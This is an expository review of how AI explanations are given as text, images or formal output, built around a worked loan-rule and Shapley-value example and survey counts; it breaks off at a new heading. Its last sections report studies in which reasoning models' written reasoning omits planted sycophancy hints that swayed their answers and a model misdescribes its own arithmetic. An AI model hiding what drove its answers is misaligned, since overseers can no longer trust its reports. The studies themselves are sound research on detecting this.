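# Text, images and formal output as modes of AI explanation, and how to measure their effects on users

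## What an explanation mode is, with one decision explained in three modes

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways for people to find out why an AI system gave a particular output, or how the system works in general. Many models used in medicine, finance and transport are too complicated for people to understand by inspecting them directly, so researchers build methods that produce explanations, such as a sentence, a chart, a coloured overlay on a photograph or a logical rule. An explanation's mode is the form it takes. Most explanations use text, images or formal output. Text is ordinary language, images include charts and pictures, and formal output is anything written in notation whose symbols have exact meanings, such as a logical rule, a formula or a proof.

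Two definitions of explainability make it depend on the addressee, the person or machine that receives the explanation. Chazette and colleagues, cited in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), call a system explainable if something gives information that enables an addressee to understand an aspect of the system in some context. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) also ties explainability to a target group and to a particular thing that needs explaining. It allows the explainer to be the system itself, another system or a human expert.

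In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the explainable-AI programme of the US military research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) argue that a text or diagram is only a candidate explanation until it has a good effect on a particular person, given what that person already knows and wants. This is partly right, since a proof explains little to people who can't follow it. But this definition makes experiments awkward to describe, because if misleading material doesn't count as an explanation, researchers could never find that an explanation misled someone. It is easier to call the candidate an explanation whatever its effect, and to measure that effect separately.

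### One loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank decides on small loans with a rule. It approves an application if the applicant has a high income and no past default, or if she has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if she does not. Write H for high income, C for a clean record (no past default) and G for a guarantor:

approve = (H AND C) OR G

The bank approves an applicant who has a high income, no default and no guarantor. Real lenders use more complicated models, but this rule is small enough that anyone can check what an explanation leaves out.

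A text explanation might read, "We approved your loan because you have a high income and no past default." An image could be a bar chart of how much each fact contributed to the approval, with bars of 0.5 for income, 0.5 for the clean record and 0 for the guarantor. A formal output could be {H, C}, the smallest set of facts about her that guarantees approval whatever the other facts are.

It is tempting to call these one explanation in three forms. But the content changes along with the form: the sentence gives reasons, the bars give amounts, and the set gives a guarantee. Mueller and colleagues keep form and content apart in a table with two columns. Under format, or how someone expresses an explanation, they list visualisations such as heat maps, text, formal expressions, process diagrams, networks, tables, timelines and trees. Under reference, or what the explanation is about, they list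 examples, features and their weights, goals, algorithms, events and causes, among others. The sorting is loose in places. "Abstractions" sits among the formats, though abstractness looks like a property of content, and proofs sit under reference although a proof is also a way of writing something down. Still, the division itself works, since the same content can appear in each of the three modes:

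| Content | Text | Image | Formal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | "Income and the clean record contributed half each, the guarantor entry nothing." | Three bars of height 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | φ(H) = 0.5, φ(C) = 0.5, φ(G) = 0 |
| Guarantee | "High income and a clean record together guarantee approval. Neither does so alone." | An arrow to "approved" from a bracket around both boxes, and none from either box alone | H ∧ C ⇒ approve; H ⇏ approve; C ⇏ approve |

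Other papers divide the formats differently, and they disagree mostly about how to classify numbers and rules. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) treats numerical explanations as a separate category alongside visual, textual and interactive ones, but notes that visual explanations often start out as numerical ones. In the loan example, an algorithm computes three numbers and a program then draws them as a chart. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 publications, reports a division into visual, verbal and analytic formats, where the analytic group includes both numerical metrics and data graphics. Numbers seem to fit better as content than as a format, since a sentence, a chart or an equation can present them.

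Rules are harder to classify. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* treats them as text, while *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, treats them as a separate format, with this example: (Country = USA) ∧ (28 < Age ≤ 37) → (Salary > 50K). The classification depends on whether the words have exact semantics. If "AND" stands for the logical operator, with its truth table, the rule is formal even if the rest is in English. The "and" in the bank's sentence to its customer is not defined this way.

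*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) does not treat counterfactual explanations ("with a past default, you would have been refused") as a separate type, because they answer a different question but still take one of the existing forms. The delivery channel does not determine the mode either. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) separates an explanation's content and format from its medium and from the protocol for providing it, so a sentence over the telephone and the same sentence in a letter are both text.

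The word "modality" causes a more stubborn confusion, because many researchers also use it for the kind of data a model takes in. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) uses "multimodal" for three situations: the model takes in several kinds of data, the explanation uses several forms, or the explanation's form differs from the kind of data the model takes in. A classifier that labels photographs and justifies its answers in English therefore counts as multimodal, although it takes in only images and explains itself only in text. This usage makes sense for people who build such systems, but only the explanation side matters for studying how a form affects readers. The loan rule takes in three yes-or-no entries, which does not determine whether its explanation should be a sentence or a chart.

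### One decision or the whole system

All three explanations of the loan are local, meaning that they concern one case. A global explanation covers the whole system, which here would be the full rule. Because this applicant had no guarantor, neither {H, C} nor the bar chart shows that a guarantor alone would have been enough. Mueller and colleagues note that people tend to want an account of how a system works while they are learning to use it, and reasons for particular outputs once they are working with it. Local and global explanations can both be given in any mode. For example, the bank could publish its rule as a paragraph, a flow chart or a formula.

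*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) defines self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime, which places it among local explanations. It is narrower than XAI in that respect, but wider in that it covers complex technical systems generally, and the explanation need not refer to what happens inside them. If the bank's software prints a reason with every decision, it is self-explaining. If an analyst runs an attribution tool over last month's decisions, she is doing XAI on a system that may explain nothing by itself. *In Terms of Explainability* requires the explaining system and the explained system to be identical. Beyer and colleagues allow an external component to produce the explanation and count it as part of the extended system. Their looser rule is probably more useful in engineering,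 though almost any model with an added explainer could then qualify, provided the explainer runs along with it.

### Faithful, correct and convincing

An explanation can be good or bad in several largely independent ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, measure a third property, explanation correctness. They define it as how clinically and factually correct the information in an explanation is, and had three radiologists rate it on a scale from 1 to 7. In their usage, an explanation can be largely accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong, and vice versa.

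The loan example shows that an explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the bank has replaced its rule with a trained model that, unknown to the staff, looks only at income. The sentence "because you have a high income and no past default" is still true of the applicant and sounds right, but it is unfaithful because her credit record played no part in the decision. If the original rule is in force but the credit file wrongly says "no default", the same sentence is faithful, because the software relied on that entry, but incorrect, because she did default once. If a badly trained model approves every application that arrives on a Tuesday, "because you applied on a Tuesday" is faithful and correct, but hardly anyone would find it a convincing reason to lend money.

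Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, warns against treating a sound argument for an answer as a description of how the model reached it. This mistake is easy to make because a reader usually sees the argument but not the model. Jacovi and Goldberg say it typically arises when a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, writes a text about the model's decision. Such training rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where faithfulness has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes the objection more general by treating the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in its own right, since an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right.

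### Where the bars come from

The bars in the loan chart are Shapley values, a method of dividing credit that Lloyd Shapley introduced for cooperative games in 1953. The idea is to let the facts "arrive" one at a time, in every possible order, and to credit each fact with the average change it makes on arrival. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the formula, here with F for the set of all n facts:

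$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term v(S) is the rule's output, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, when the facts in S have the applicant's values and all other facts have baseline values. Here the baseline is all zeros, meaning low income, a past default and no guarantor. With this baseline, v is 0 for the empty set, {H} and {C}, and 1 for {H, C}. Adding G to any of these sets does not change v, because neither the applicant nor the baseline has a guarantor.

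With three facts, the fraction in the formula is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one fact and 1/3 when it holds two. For high income the sum is:

- S empty: 1/3 × (0 − 0) = 0
- S = {C}: 1/6 × (1 − 0) = 1/6
- S = {G}: 1/6 × (0 − 0) = 0
- S = {C, G}: 1/3 × (1 − 0) = 1/3

The total for income is 1/2. The clean record gets 1/2 by the same steps, and the guarantor gets 0. The three values add up to 1, the difference between approval and the baseline's refusal. In words, income changes the outcome only when it is added after the clean record, which happens in half of the orders.

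The bar lengths depend on the baseline, so a bar chart that does not state its baseline is incomplete. If the baseline were an ideal applicant with a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, all three bars would be zero, because the bank would approve that applicant too, and replacing any or all of those facts with the real applicant's would not change the decision.

### The same bars for a different rule

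Now change one word, so that either a high income or a clean record is enough:

approve = (H OR C) OR G

The same applicant applies and the bank approves her again. This time v is 1 for {H}, for {C} and for {H, C}. High income contributes 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S is {G}, and nothing when S contains the clean record, because approval is then already certain. The total is again 1/2, because income now matters only when it is added before the clean record, rather than after it as previously, and each happens in half of the orders. The chart is identical to the previous one.

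The bank's sentence, "Because you have a high income and no past default", is also natural under either rule, since a list of reasons in English does not settle whether both were required. Only the formal explanation changes, from {H, C} to a choice of two smaller sets, {H} or {C}. The difference matters to the customer. If she defaults on something next year, keeps her income and applies again without a guarantor, the OR rule will approve her but the AND rule will refuse her.

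*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot show synergy or redundancy between features. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the missing quantity, the interaction effect, as the difference between what two features achieve together and the sum of what each achieves alone. For income and the clean record, the interaction effect is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1 under the AND rule and 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 under the OR rule. This difference does not appear in the chart because, according to *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023), the Shapley calculation divides an interaction's effect equally among the features involved. Each feature therefore gets 0 + ½(+1) = 0.5 under the AND rule and 1 + ½(−1) = 0.5 under the OR rule.

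A bar chart can show the difference between the AND and OR rules if it includes interactions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* describes extended Shapley values that separate out interactions, up to a full decomposition. For the loan, the full decomposition would have bars of 0, 0 and +1 for income, record and their interaction under the AND rule, and 1, 1 and −1 under the OR rule. The bank can make the same distinction in text by adding "and either would have been enough".

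### Equal information, unequal effort

Larkin and Simon (1987) distinguish two kinds of equivalence between representations in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A diagram can therefore save its reader a great deal of work even when it contains no more information than a paragraph.

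In *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, Waszek (2023) retells a small geometry problem that Simon had used earlier to make the point. In a rectangle ABCD, AB is twice as long as BC, E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of CD. Do the lines EF and AC cross inside the rectangle? A patient reader could derive the answer from these sentences and the axioms of plane geometry, but someone with a sketch only has to look.

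Larkin and Simon trace such savings to three processes: search, recognition and inference. Text presents information in a single sequence, so the items a reader needs for one inference may be far apart. A diagram arranges information by location, so those items are often close together, which makes search easier. People also recognize a peak or a smooth curve at once in plotted points but miss it in a table of the same coordinates. Larkin and Simon find that inference itself depends much less on the form. For explanations, this suggests that readers should find the largest of thirty contributions more easily in a bar chart than in a paragraph listing the same numbers, but that the chart should help only slightly when there are three.

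How much work a representation saves also depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon write that a logician who has A and "A implies B" in front of her sees B immediately, in the same sense that a chess expert sees an open file that a novice does not. Physics students who lack the skill of reasoning from diagrams find them largely useless. Waszek criticizes Simon's approach because it never compares representations in themselves, only representations together with a particular way of using them. That seems right, and Larkin and Simon partly concede it in their paper. So a claim about explanation modes such as "charts are easier than text" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the reader and the task.

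The three loan explanations fail the earlier test because they don't give equal information. A reader who knows all the smallest guaranteeing sets, and knows that a favourable fact never counts against an applicant, can work out the bars. The reverse is impossible because both rules produce the same bars. Suppose an experimenter shows the chart to one group and the guaranteeing set to another, then asks whether the bank would still have approved this applicant if she had once defaulted. Readers of the set can answer, but readers of the chart have to guess, however well it is drawn. The formal explanation would score higher than the image because it contained the information needed to answer, so the result wouldn't show that the formal mode works better. To test the mode, the experimenter has to compare explanations within a row of the table above, where the content stays the same.

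That is easy to arrange for a toy rule and much harder for the explanations that real systems produce. In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, the visual explanation was a heat map over the radiograph, and the textual explanation was a generated sentence that could give the location, size, severity and certainty of a finding. A reader could not reconstruct either from the other. Comparing them is still worthwhile because a hospital has to choose among the tools that exist, but a difference in the doctors' performance could come from the use of words, from the extra information in them, or from both.

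## How often each mode is used, and why self-explaining systems favour text

The evidence that self-explaining systems favour text comes mainly from a systematic review by Beyer and colleagues. They compared the modes that self-explaining systems use with those in a wider sample of explainable systems, and found "a distinct emphasis on textual explanations" in the self-explaining ones. They think this suggests a concern for human comprehension. The finding rests on only 24 systems, and how the reviewers selected them probably accounts for part of it.

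### From 507 papers to 24 systems

Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries for papers published after 2000 that mention explanation and systems together with a term such as "self-explanation", "self-interpretation", "self-diagnosis" or "self-reflection". By April 2025 they had found 507 papers. They kept 154 after screening titles, abstracts and keywords, and 105 after reading the full texts. Thirteen of these were literature reviews, and they judged that 24 of the other 92 described self-explaining systems. The search could easily have missed a system that explains itself if its designers only ever called it "explainable".

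Even 24 is a generous count, because Beyer and colleagues applied their definition with some flexibility, given that few existing approaches clearly meet it. They propose six Levels of Self-Explainability, modelled on the Levels of Autonomy, to show how far each approach has got. The right-hand column below applies each level to the bank's loan software.

| Level | What the system can do | The loan software at that level |
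|---|---|---|
| 0: No explainability | It gives no explanation | It prints "approved" |
| 1: Explainability | It holds an explanation that someone can call up while it runs | A clerk can look up the reasons for an approval |
| 2: Self-explainability | It recognises when its behaviour needs explaining, and explains it unasked | It detects an unusual refusal and sends the reasons along with it |
| 3: Target-specific | It tailors explanations to different groups | The customer gets a sentence and the auditor gets the rule |
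| 4: Adaptable | It improves its own explanations or answers follow-up questions | The customer can ask for more detail about her credit record |
| 5: Full | It explains past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group | It can also tell her what a guarantor would have changed |

In the summary table by Beyer and colleagues, no built system gets past Level 2. Five reach Level 2 and eight stay at Level 1, which the paper describes as ready for self-explainability but not yet self-explaining. The remaining eleven entries are concepts or theories, so their levels reflect what the designers hope to achieve. Only one of these, MAB-EX, reaches Level 4. It is a framework for machines that software monitors and controls, and it has not been built.

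A system has to reach Level 3 before it can give different groups different explanations. No built system in the sample reaches that level, so a designer must have chosen each system's mode in advance. A count of modes therefore shows what designers expected to suit their users, not what users chose or what helped them.

### Text is ahead mostly in the plans

Beyer and colleagues compare the modes in a chart and give no counts in the text. The numbers below are tallied from their brief descriptions of the 24 systems and are not a result they published. "Built" covers the systems they do not mark as conceptual, and a system with two modes counts in two rows.

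| Mode | In a built system | Only planned or in theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Image | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Formal output | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mode unstated or unclear | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Twelve systems have text explanations and seven have images, but in five of the twelve the text was only planned or described in theory. Ziesche and colleagues, for example, built a system that detects anomalies in a model car's behaviour and sorts them by cause, and they plan to add explanations later using ready-made phrases. Among the systems that already produce explanations, seven use text, seven use images, and five use both.

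The tally is rough, since a third of the descriptions don't specify the mode and a short summary can easily omit a chart. It also doesn't refute the finding. Beyer and colleagues compare self-explaining systems with a wider sample, and equal use of text and images could still be an unusual amount of text if images dominate elsewhere. Their descriptions cover only the self-explaining systems, so they can't be used for a similar tally of the wider sample. But the tally does suggest, more modestly, that engineers who want a system to explain itself usually intend it to use words, and that the systems they have finished use pictures about as often as words.

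### A definition that mostly removes pictures

Beyer and colleagues require an explanation of behaviour to name the behaviour and to have three parts: the important features that led to it, at least one reason for it, and the steps that shaped it. They would therefore accept "A occurred because of B, C and D" but not "Because of B, C and D" alone.

The bank's sentence "We approved your loan because you have a high income and no past default" would probably count as an explanation under this definition. The bar chart would not, because it only shows how much each fact contributed. Beyer and colleagues exclude every method in their sample that uses LIME or SHAP, two popular tools for feature attribution, because they only rank features by importance. LIME changes an input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP computes Shapley values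 like those in the loan chart.

Most heat maps fail as explanations for a similar reason. Beyer and colleagues point out that when a program highlights the pixels that mattered for a diagnosis, a medical professional still has to work out what connects the image, the highlighted pixels and the diagnosis. They conclude that the heat map may help the professional but does not explain the diagnosis.

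This rule is about content, so it would also exclude a sentence saying that income and the clean record contributed half each. In practice, feature attributions usually reach people as bar charts or heat maps, so the rule excludes far more pictures than sentences. One system that uses a heat map to help detect camouflaged objects did qualify, but it also states whether an object is present at all and gives percentages for the parts that break the camouflage most. The only two decision-tree systems that qualified both add text to their pictures. Beyer and colleagues required such systems to include something that actively explains, because they regard a readable tree as interpretable but not yet as an explanation.

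Part of the difference between self-explaining systems and the wider sample comes from how self-explaining systems are defined. The definition excludes most heat maps and importance rankings, which remain in the wider sample. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. The best check would be to return to the self-explaining group every attribution method that produces its output while the system runs, and then count the modes again.

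Under the strict definition, an explanation only needs the right parts, and a fluent text can have all of them without being faithful. One of the 24 systems, by Rashid and colleagues, prompts a language model to decide whether a web address is a phishing attempt and to justify its answer within forty words. The justification qualifies if it names the features, the reason and the verdict. A SHAP chart of the same decision would not qualify, even though it would be computed from the model's actual outputs. It seems odd to accept the text automatically and exclude the chart. The strict definition does have some merit, because a list of weights leaves readers to work out the reasons themselves, and the same bars can fit two different loan rules.

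### Whether concern for readers explains it

Beyer and colleagues argue instead that other machines can easily process mathematical or formal explanations, while people often prefer text or images, so an emphasis on text suggests that designers want people to understand the explanations.

Some designers' statements fit this account. Drechsler and colleagues, whose proposal is among the 24, want to present chains of cause and effect in mathematical form or, preferably, in words. A contribution to *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a research seminar report, describes a store of explanations in which each object explains one decision that a system made while adapting or learning. Its designers consider these objects clear enough for software engineers but plan to turn them into text for non-experts. Beyer and colleagues also find that papers on self-explaining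 systems mention individualised explanations and the choice of format proportionally more often than papers in the sample as a whole.

This explains why designers choose text over formal notation, but not why they choose it over images. The reviewers assume that people like both text and images, so a designer who cared only about human comprehension could just as well have used a diagram.

Beyer and colleagues find that self-explaining systems and the wider sample address largely the same groups, and they suggest that both may share the aim of improving human understanding. If they do, that aim can't explain why self-explaining systems favour text. Designers of self-explaining systems may care more about this aim, or may have readers with less expertise in mind within the same broad groups. But their choice of text is weak evidence for either possibility, since it could have much more ordinary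 causes.

### Templates, language models, vehicles and homes

One reason these systems favour text is that simple text is easy to produce. A program can store a sentence with blanks and fill them in when something happens. Beyer and colleagues describe the conversational interface of one decision-tree system as relatively simple and pattern-based. An older assistant for household electronics also relies on linguistic patterns and knowledge its designers entered beforehand, and the model-car project plans to do something similar. Designing a diagram that stays readable whatever the system does is probably harder.

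Language models also make fluent text easy to produce, but they can't have caused much of this sample's lean towards text, because only one of the 24 systems, the phishing classifier, is described as using a language model. A new search would probably find more, since Beyer and colleagues note that language-oriented approaches increasingly use large language models. The count would then shift further towards text because of the available technology, whatever designers thought about their readers.

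The kind of system may matter more, because text is more common than images only in autonomous traffic and smart environments such as homes. These account for eleven of the 24 systems in the table by Beyer and colleagues. By the same rough tally, six of the eleven use or plan text and only one uses images. Among the other thirteen, six use or plan text and six use images.

The preference for text makes some sense, because what needs explaining in a car or a house is usually an event. If the blinds close by themselves, a sentence such as "the blinds closed because the room was above 26 degrees" explains why. A thermostat also has no picture to use in its explanation, unlike a system that classifies photographs. Zhang and colleagues find a related pattern in the interactive systems they survey, where chatbots and pop-up messages give explanations only in text, while dashboards, desktop applications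 and mobile apps rely mainly on visual elements. A self-explaining system at Level 2 gives an explanation when something unusual happens, so its output is more like a pop-up than a dashboard.

This is still uncertain, though, because four of the six text systems for vehicles and smart environments are also among the five whose text is only planned or theoretical. The kind of system and the stage of development therefore overlap almost completely, and a sample of 24 is too small to separate their effects. Text's lead could disappear if developers finish those systems and add a map or floor plan beside the text.

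### Surveys that find more pictures

Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, review 146 papers about the interfaces through which AI systems present explanations. They included only papers that involve a study with users. Their count of modes puts images first:

| Mode, as Cappuccio and colleagues label it | Count |
|---|---|
| Visual | 76 |
| Text | 50 |
| Natural language | 6 |
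| Audio | 3 |
| Tangible | 2 |
| Video | 1 |
| Other | 2 |

Heat maps are the most frequent kind of visualisation, and bar charts and trend lines are also common. Even if "text" and "natural language" never overlap, written or spoken language totals only 56, well below the 76 for visualisation.

Cappuccio and colleagues write that the literature seems to prefer hybrids of text and images, but their table has no row for combinations, and its counts add up to only 140 for 146 papers. If many interfaces combined two modes and the table counted each mode, the total should be well above 146. Perhaps they gave each paper a single label for its main mode. If so, the table understates how much text accompanies the charts, and the order of the two leading modes is more reliable than the ratio between them.

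The counts are 76 to 50 in favour of images in Cappuccio and colleagues' sample and 12 to 7 in favour of text in Beyer and colleagues' sample of self-explaining systems. The two samples differ in too many other ways to conclude from these counts that self-explaining systems are different. Cappuccio and colleagues accept explanations of any kind, and their sample includes many of the methods that Beyer and colleagues rejected. Feature importance, Shapley values and saliency masks make up 71 of the 160 techniques they counted. The stricter definition would presumably have excluded a large share of their heat maps and bar charts.

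The samples also cover different applications. Health is the largest domain in Cappuccio and colleagues' sample, with 38 papers, followed by finance and economics with 20, while mobility has only four. Only one system in the self-explaining sample is medical. Medicine produces scans, which a program can colour in, so a sample with many medical papers will tend to contain many heat maps.

Zhang and colleagues' survey is more comparable to the survey of interfaces, since it too included only studies with real users. Of its 100 articles, 85 describe the design of the explanation in detail. They report that many designs use more than one mode, most often graphics with text, and that only three articles have video and one has spoken explanations. Both surveys find that sound and video are rare. They also suggest that asking whether a system uses text or images is often the wrong question, because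 many use both.

*A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Metta, Monreale and Rinzivillo, 2026) gives a much higher figure for visual techniques. It covers 155 publications from 2018 to 2025 and reports that 88.4% use "visual or quantitative-based techniques". Because this category includes numerical methods, whose results may reach the user as text, the figure is not the share of explanations presented as images. The survey also concerns models that take in several kinds of data, such as a scan together with a patient's notes, and nearly half of its applications are in healthcare. It shows that visual and quantitative methods are common in multimodal explainable AI, but it can't be used to estimate how much less text people get from these methods than from self-explaining systems.

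These surveys contain little about formal output. Cappuccio and colleagues record decision rules as a technique in 14 cases but have no formal category among their modes, so a rule on a screen would have to count as text, visual or "other". Only two built systems in the self-explaining sample produce formal output. One explains protein interactions to biomedical professionals through diagrams and logical rules, and the other gives end users formulas that read somewhat like language.

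The surveys suggest that text is more prominent in work on self-explaining systems than in work on explanation interfaces, but the definition, the domains and the number of unfinished designs all tend to increase that difference. To isolate the effect of self-explanation, researchers would have to apply the same definition and coding scheme to systems from one domain, some self-explaining and some not.

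### No agreed way to measure what a mode does

Counts of how often each mode is used matter partly because researchers can't yet say which mode works better for a given reader. Beyer and colleagues find no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, either for self-explaining systems or for explainable AI in general. Each research group picks measures that seem to suit its own case. Many prefer scores that a program can compute, because user studies take time and money and computed scores are available during development. In a typical user study, participants do a task once with explanations and once without. The researchers ask whether the explanations helped, or record the time or number of clicks the task took.

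Straub, Sihler and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems*, review a neighbouring field, systems that adjust their own configuration as conditions change. They looked for approaches with an empirical evaluation and found few. Even in these, what designers tested often didn't match what they said the explanations were for, especially when the goal was trust or understanding. An emphasis on text is therefore weaker evidence of concern for users, since designers who say they want users to understand don't reliably check whether they do.

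Beyer and colleagues also note that several systems offer more than one mode or combine modes, which makes them hard to compare. They therefore call for "evaluation metrics that measure how different kinds of explanations affect users", along with ways to adapt explanations to individual users at runtime. Findings by Zhang and colleagues support the call for such metrics. Of the 126 quantitative measurements of explainability in the user studies they reviewed, only 13 recorded what people did with an explanation, such as clicking on it or spending time on it. The rest came mainly from questionnaires and other self-reports.

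Only four of the 126 concerned the mode of the explanation, a measure that Zhang and colleagues describe in terms of which presentation users prefer. In one example, participants graded each visualisation from 0 to 10. A designer can learn from such grades which visualisations people like, but not whether they understood them.

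## Textual explanations: how they are produced and what they do to readers

Text can express several things that are awkward to draw. In the loan example, the bank can give its customer a reason ("because you have a high income and no past default"), add an exception ("a guarantor would have been enough on its own") and compare two applications ("we refused you last year because your income was lower"). It can also answer her if she asks what would happen after a pay cut, whereas a printed bar chart covers only the question its designer had in mind.

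A textual explanation can just as easily cite a fact the software didn't use as one it did. Readers usually can't tell the difference from the sentence alone. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on how the system produced it.

### Four ways to produce a text

| Route | Input | Steps | Possible sentence about the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a template | A causal or rule model, and the facts of the case | Find the rule or cause that applied, pick a stored sentence, fill in the blanks | "Approved because income = high and past defaults = none." |
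| Training on human-written reasons | Past cases with the reasons people wrote, then a new case and its decision | Learn what people write about such cases, then generate something similar | "The applicant has a solid financial history." |
| Putting a feature attribution into words | The contribution of each feature, with its name | Place the numbers in a prompt and have a language model describe them | "Your income and your record contributed equally." |
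| Having a language model explain its own answer | The question, and sometimes the answer | The model writes reasoning before its answer or reasons after it | "The income covers the repayments, so I would approve." |

Few methods are more faithful than a template when the program takes its reasons from the rule that made the decision, but a template can still leave things out. If an applicant has a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, a program that stops at the first sufficient condition will mention the income and the record but not the guarantor.

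The risk is greater when the reasons come from a separate model of the system. In MAB-EX, an unbuilt framework that Beyer and colleagues describe in their review, software would monitor the machine, analyse which factors were decisive, build an explanation from an internal model of causes and effects, and present it to the user. The explanation would be only as faithful as that internal model. If the bank changed its lending rule without updating the model, customers would keep getting the old reasons. Learning the causal model from data would not easily solve this, because, as Beyer and colleagues note, data-driven methods typically capture only correlations. If most high earners at the bank also have savings accounts, the software might give a customer's savings account as the reason she got the loan.

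Training a text generator on human-written reasons can make its explanations unfaithful to the model they describe. For example, a generator that explains a lending model's decisions might be trained on the reasons loan officers gave in past cases, with training rewarding sentences that resemble theirs. If the officers usually cited a clean record in an applicant's favor, the generator's explanations will too, even when the lending model uses only income. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this kind of system.

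When a language model puts a feature attribution into words, the attribution may misrepresent the model it describes, and the language model may add something that isn't in the numbers. Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 support the sentence "your income and your record contributed equally", but not "you needed both", since the OR rule gives the same values. They also don't show why a bank cares about income. If the text adds that a high income shows the applicant can repay, that reason comes from the language model's general knowledge of lending.

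Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar gap in a related technique, the natural-language autoencoder, which describes a language model's internal activity in words. They looked at cases where an experiment had shown that changing a feature of the prompt changed the model's behaviour. The descriptions almost always covered both the feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases, so users had to guess the causal link.

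### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought, or give reasons afterwards. Only reasoning written beforehand can influence the answer, because the model takes in its own earlier words as it continues, but this reasoning may leave out some of what shaped the answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer being explained. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that the request can make a model's predictions worse.

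*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. This is a good explanation of how to add, but it omits part of what the model did.

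Barez and colleagues propose four criteria for faithful reasoning. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm and that the perimeter is therefore 30 cm.

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step, such as the 13, should change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer should come from the steps. It doesn't if the prompt contains a false hint that the total is 32 and the model copies it.
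- **Completeness:** the steps should include every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps should meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logical correctness.

A model can break several of these at once. It might write that the third side is 16 cm, then use 13 in the next line without comment and get the right perimeter. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have relied on something it did not write down.

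Soundness seems out of place among the four criteria, because a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly has to include the bad reasoning. For example, if a lending model approves every application made on a Tuesday, a faithful account of it has to include that rule. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason incorrectly, yet they treat all four criteria as necessary.

Many researchers treat chain-of-thought as if it met these criteria. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that mention chain-of-thought, and estimated that 21.7% make central claims that depend on the written reasoning reflecting the model's actual computation. Among papers on medical AI, it was 14 out of 35.

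### Testing written reasons against planted hints

In one common test, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models and added six kinds of hint, including sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, and Young measured how often the model acknowledged this in its reasoning.

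The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, it was 53.9% for sycophancy hints and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Two models can differ by 50 percentage points on the same questions, so it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general give faithful reasons.

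People often see a model's final answer but not the reasoning before it. A keyword search by Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answer texts. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. That is possible, but a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. A keyword search can also count passages where the model mentions the hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer.

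The rates also depend on how cases are counted. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. One possible reason is that a model close to the borderline between two answers may switch after any small change to the prompt. An explanation that omits the hint would then count as unfaithful even though the hint's content did not cause the switch.

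### Comparing what matters with what the text mentions

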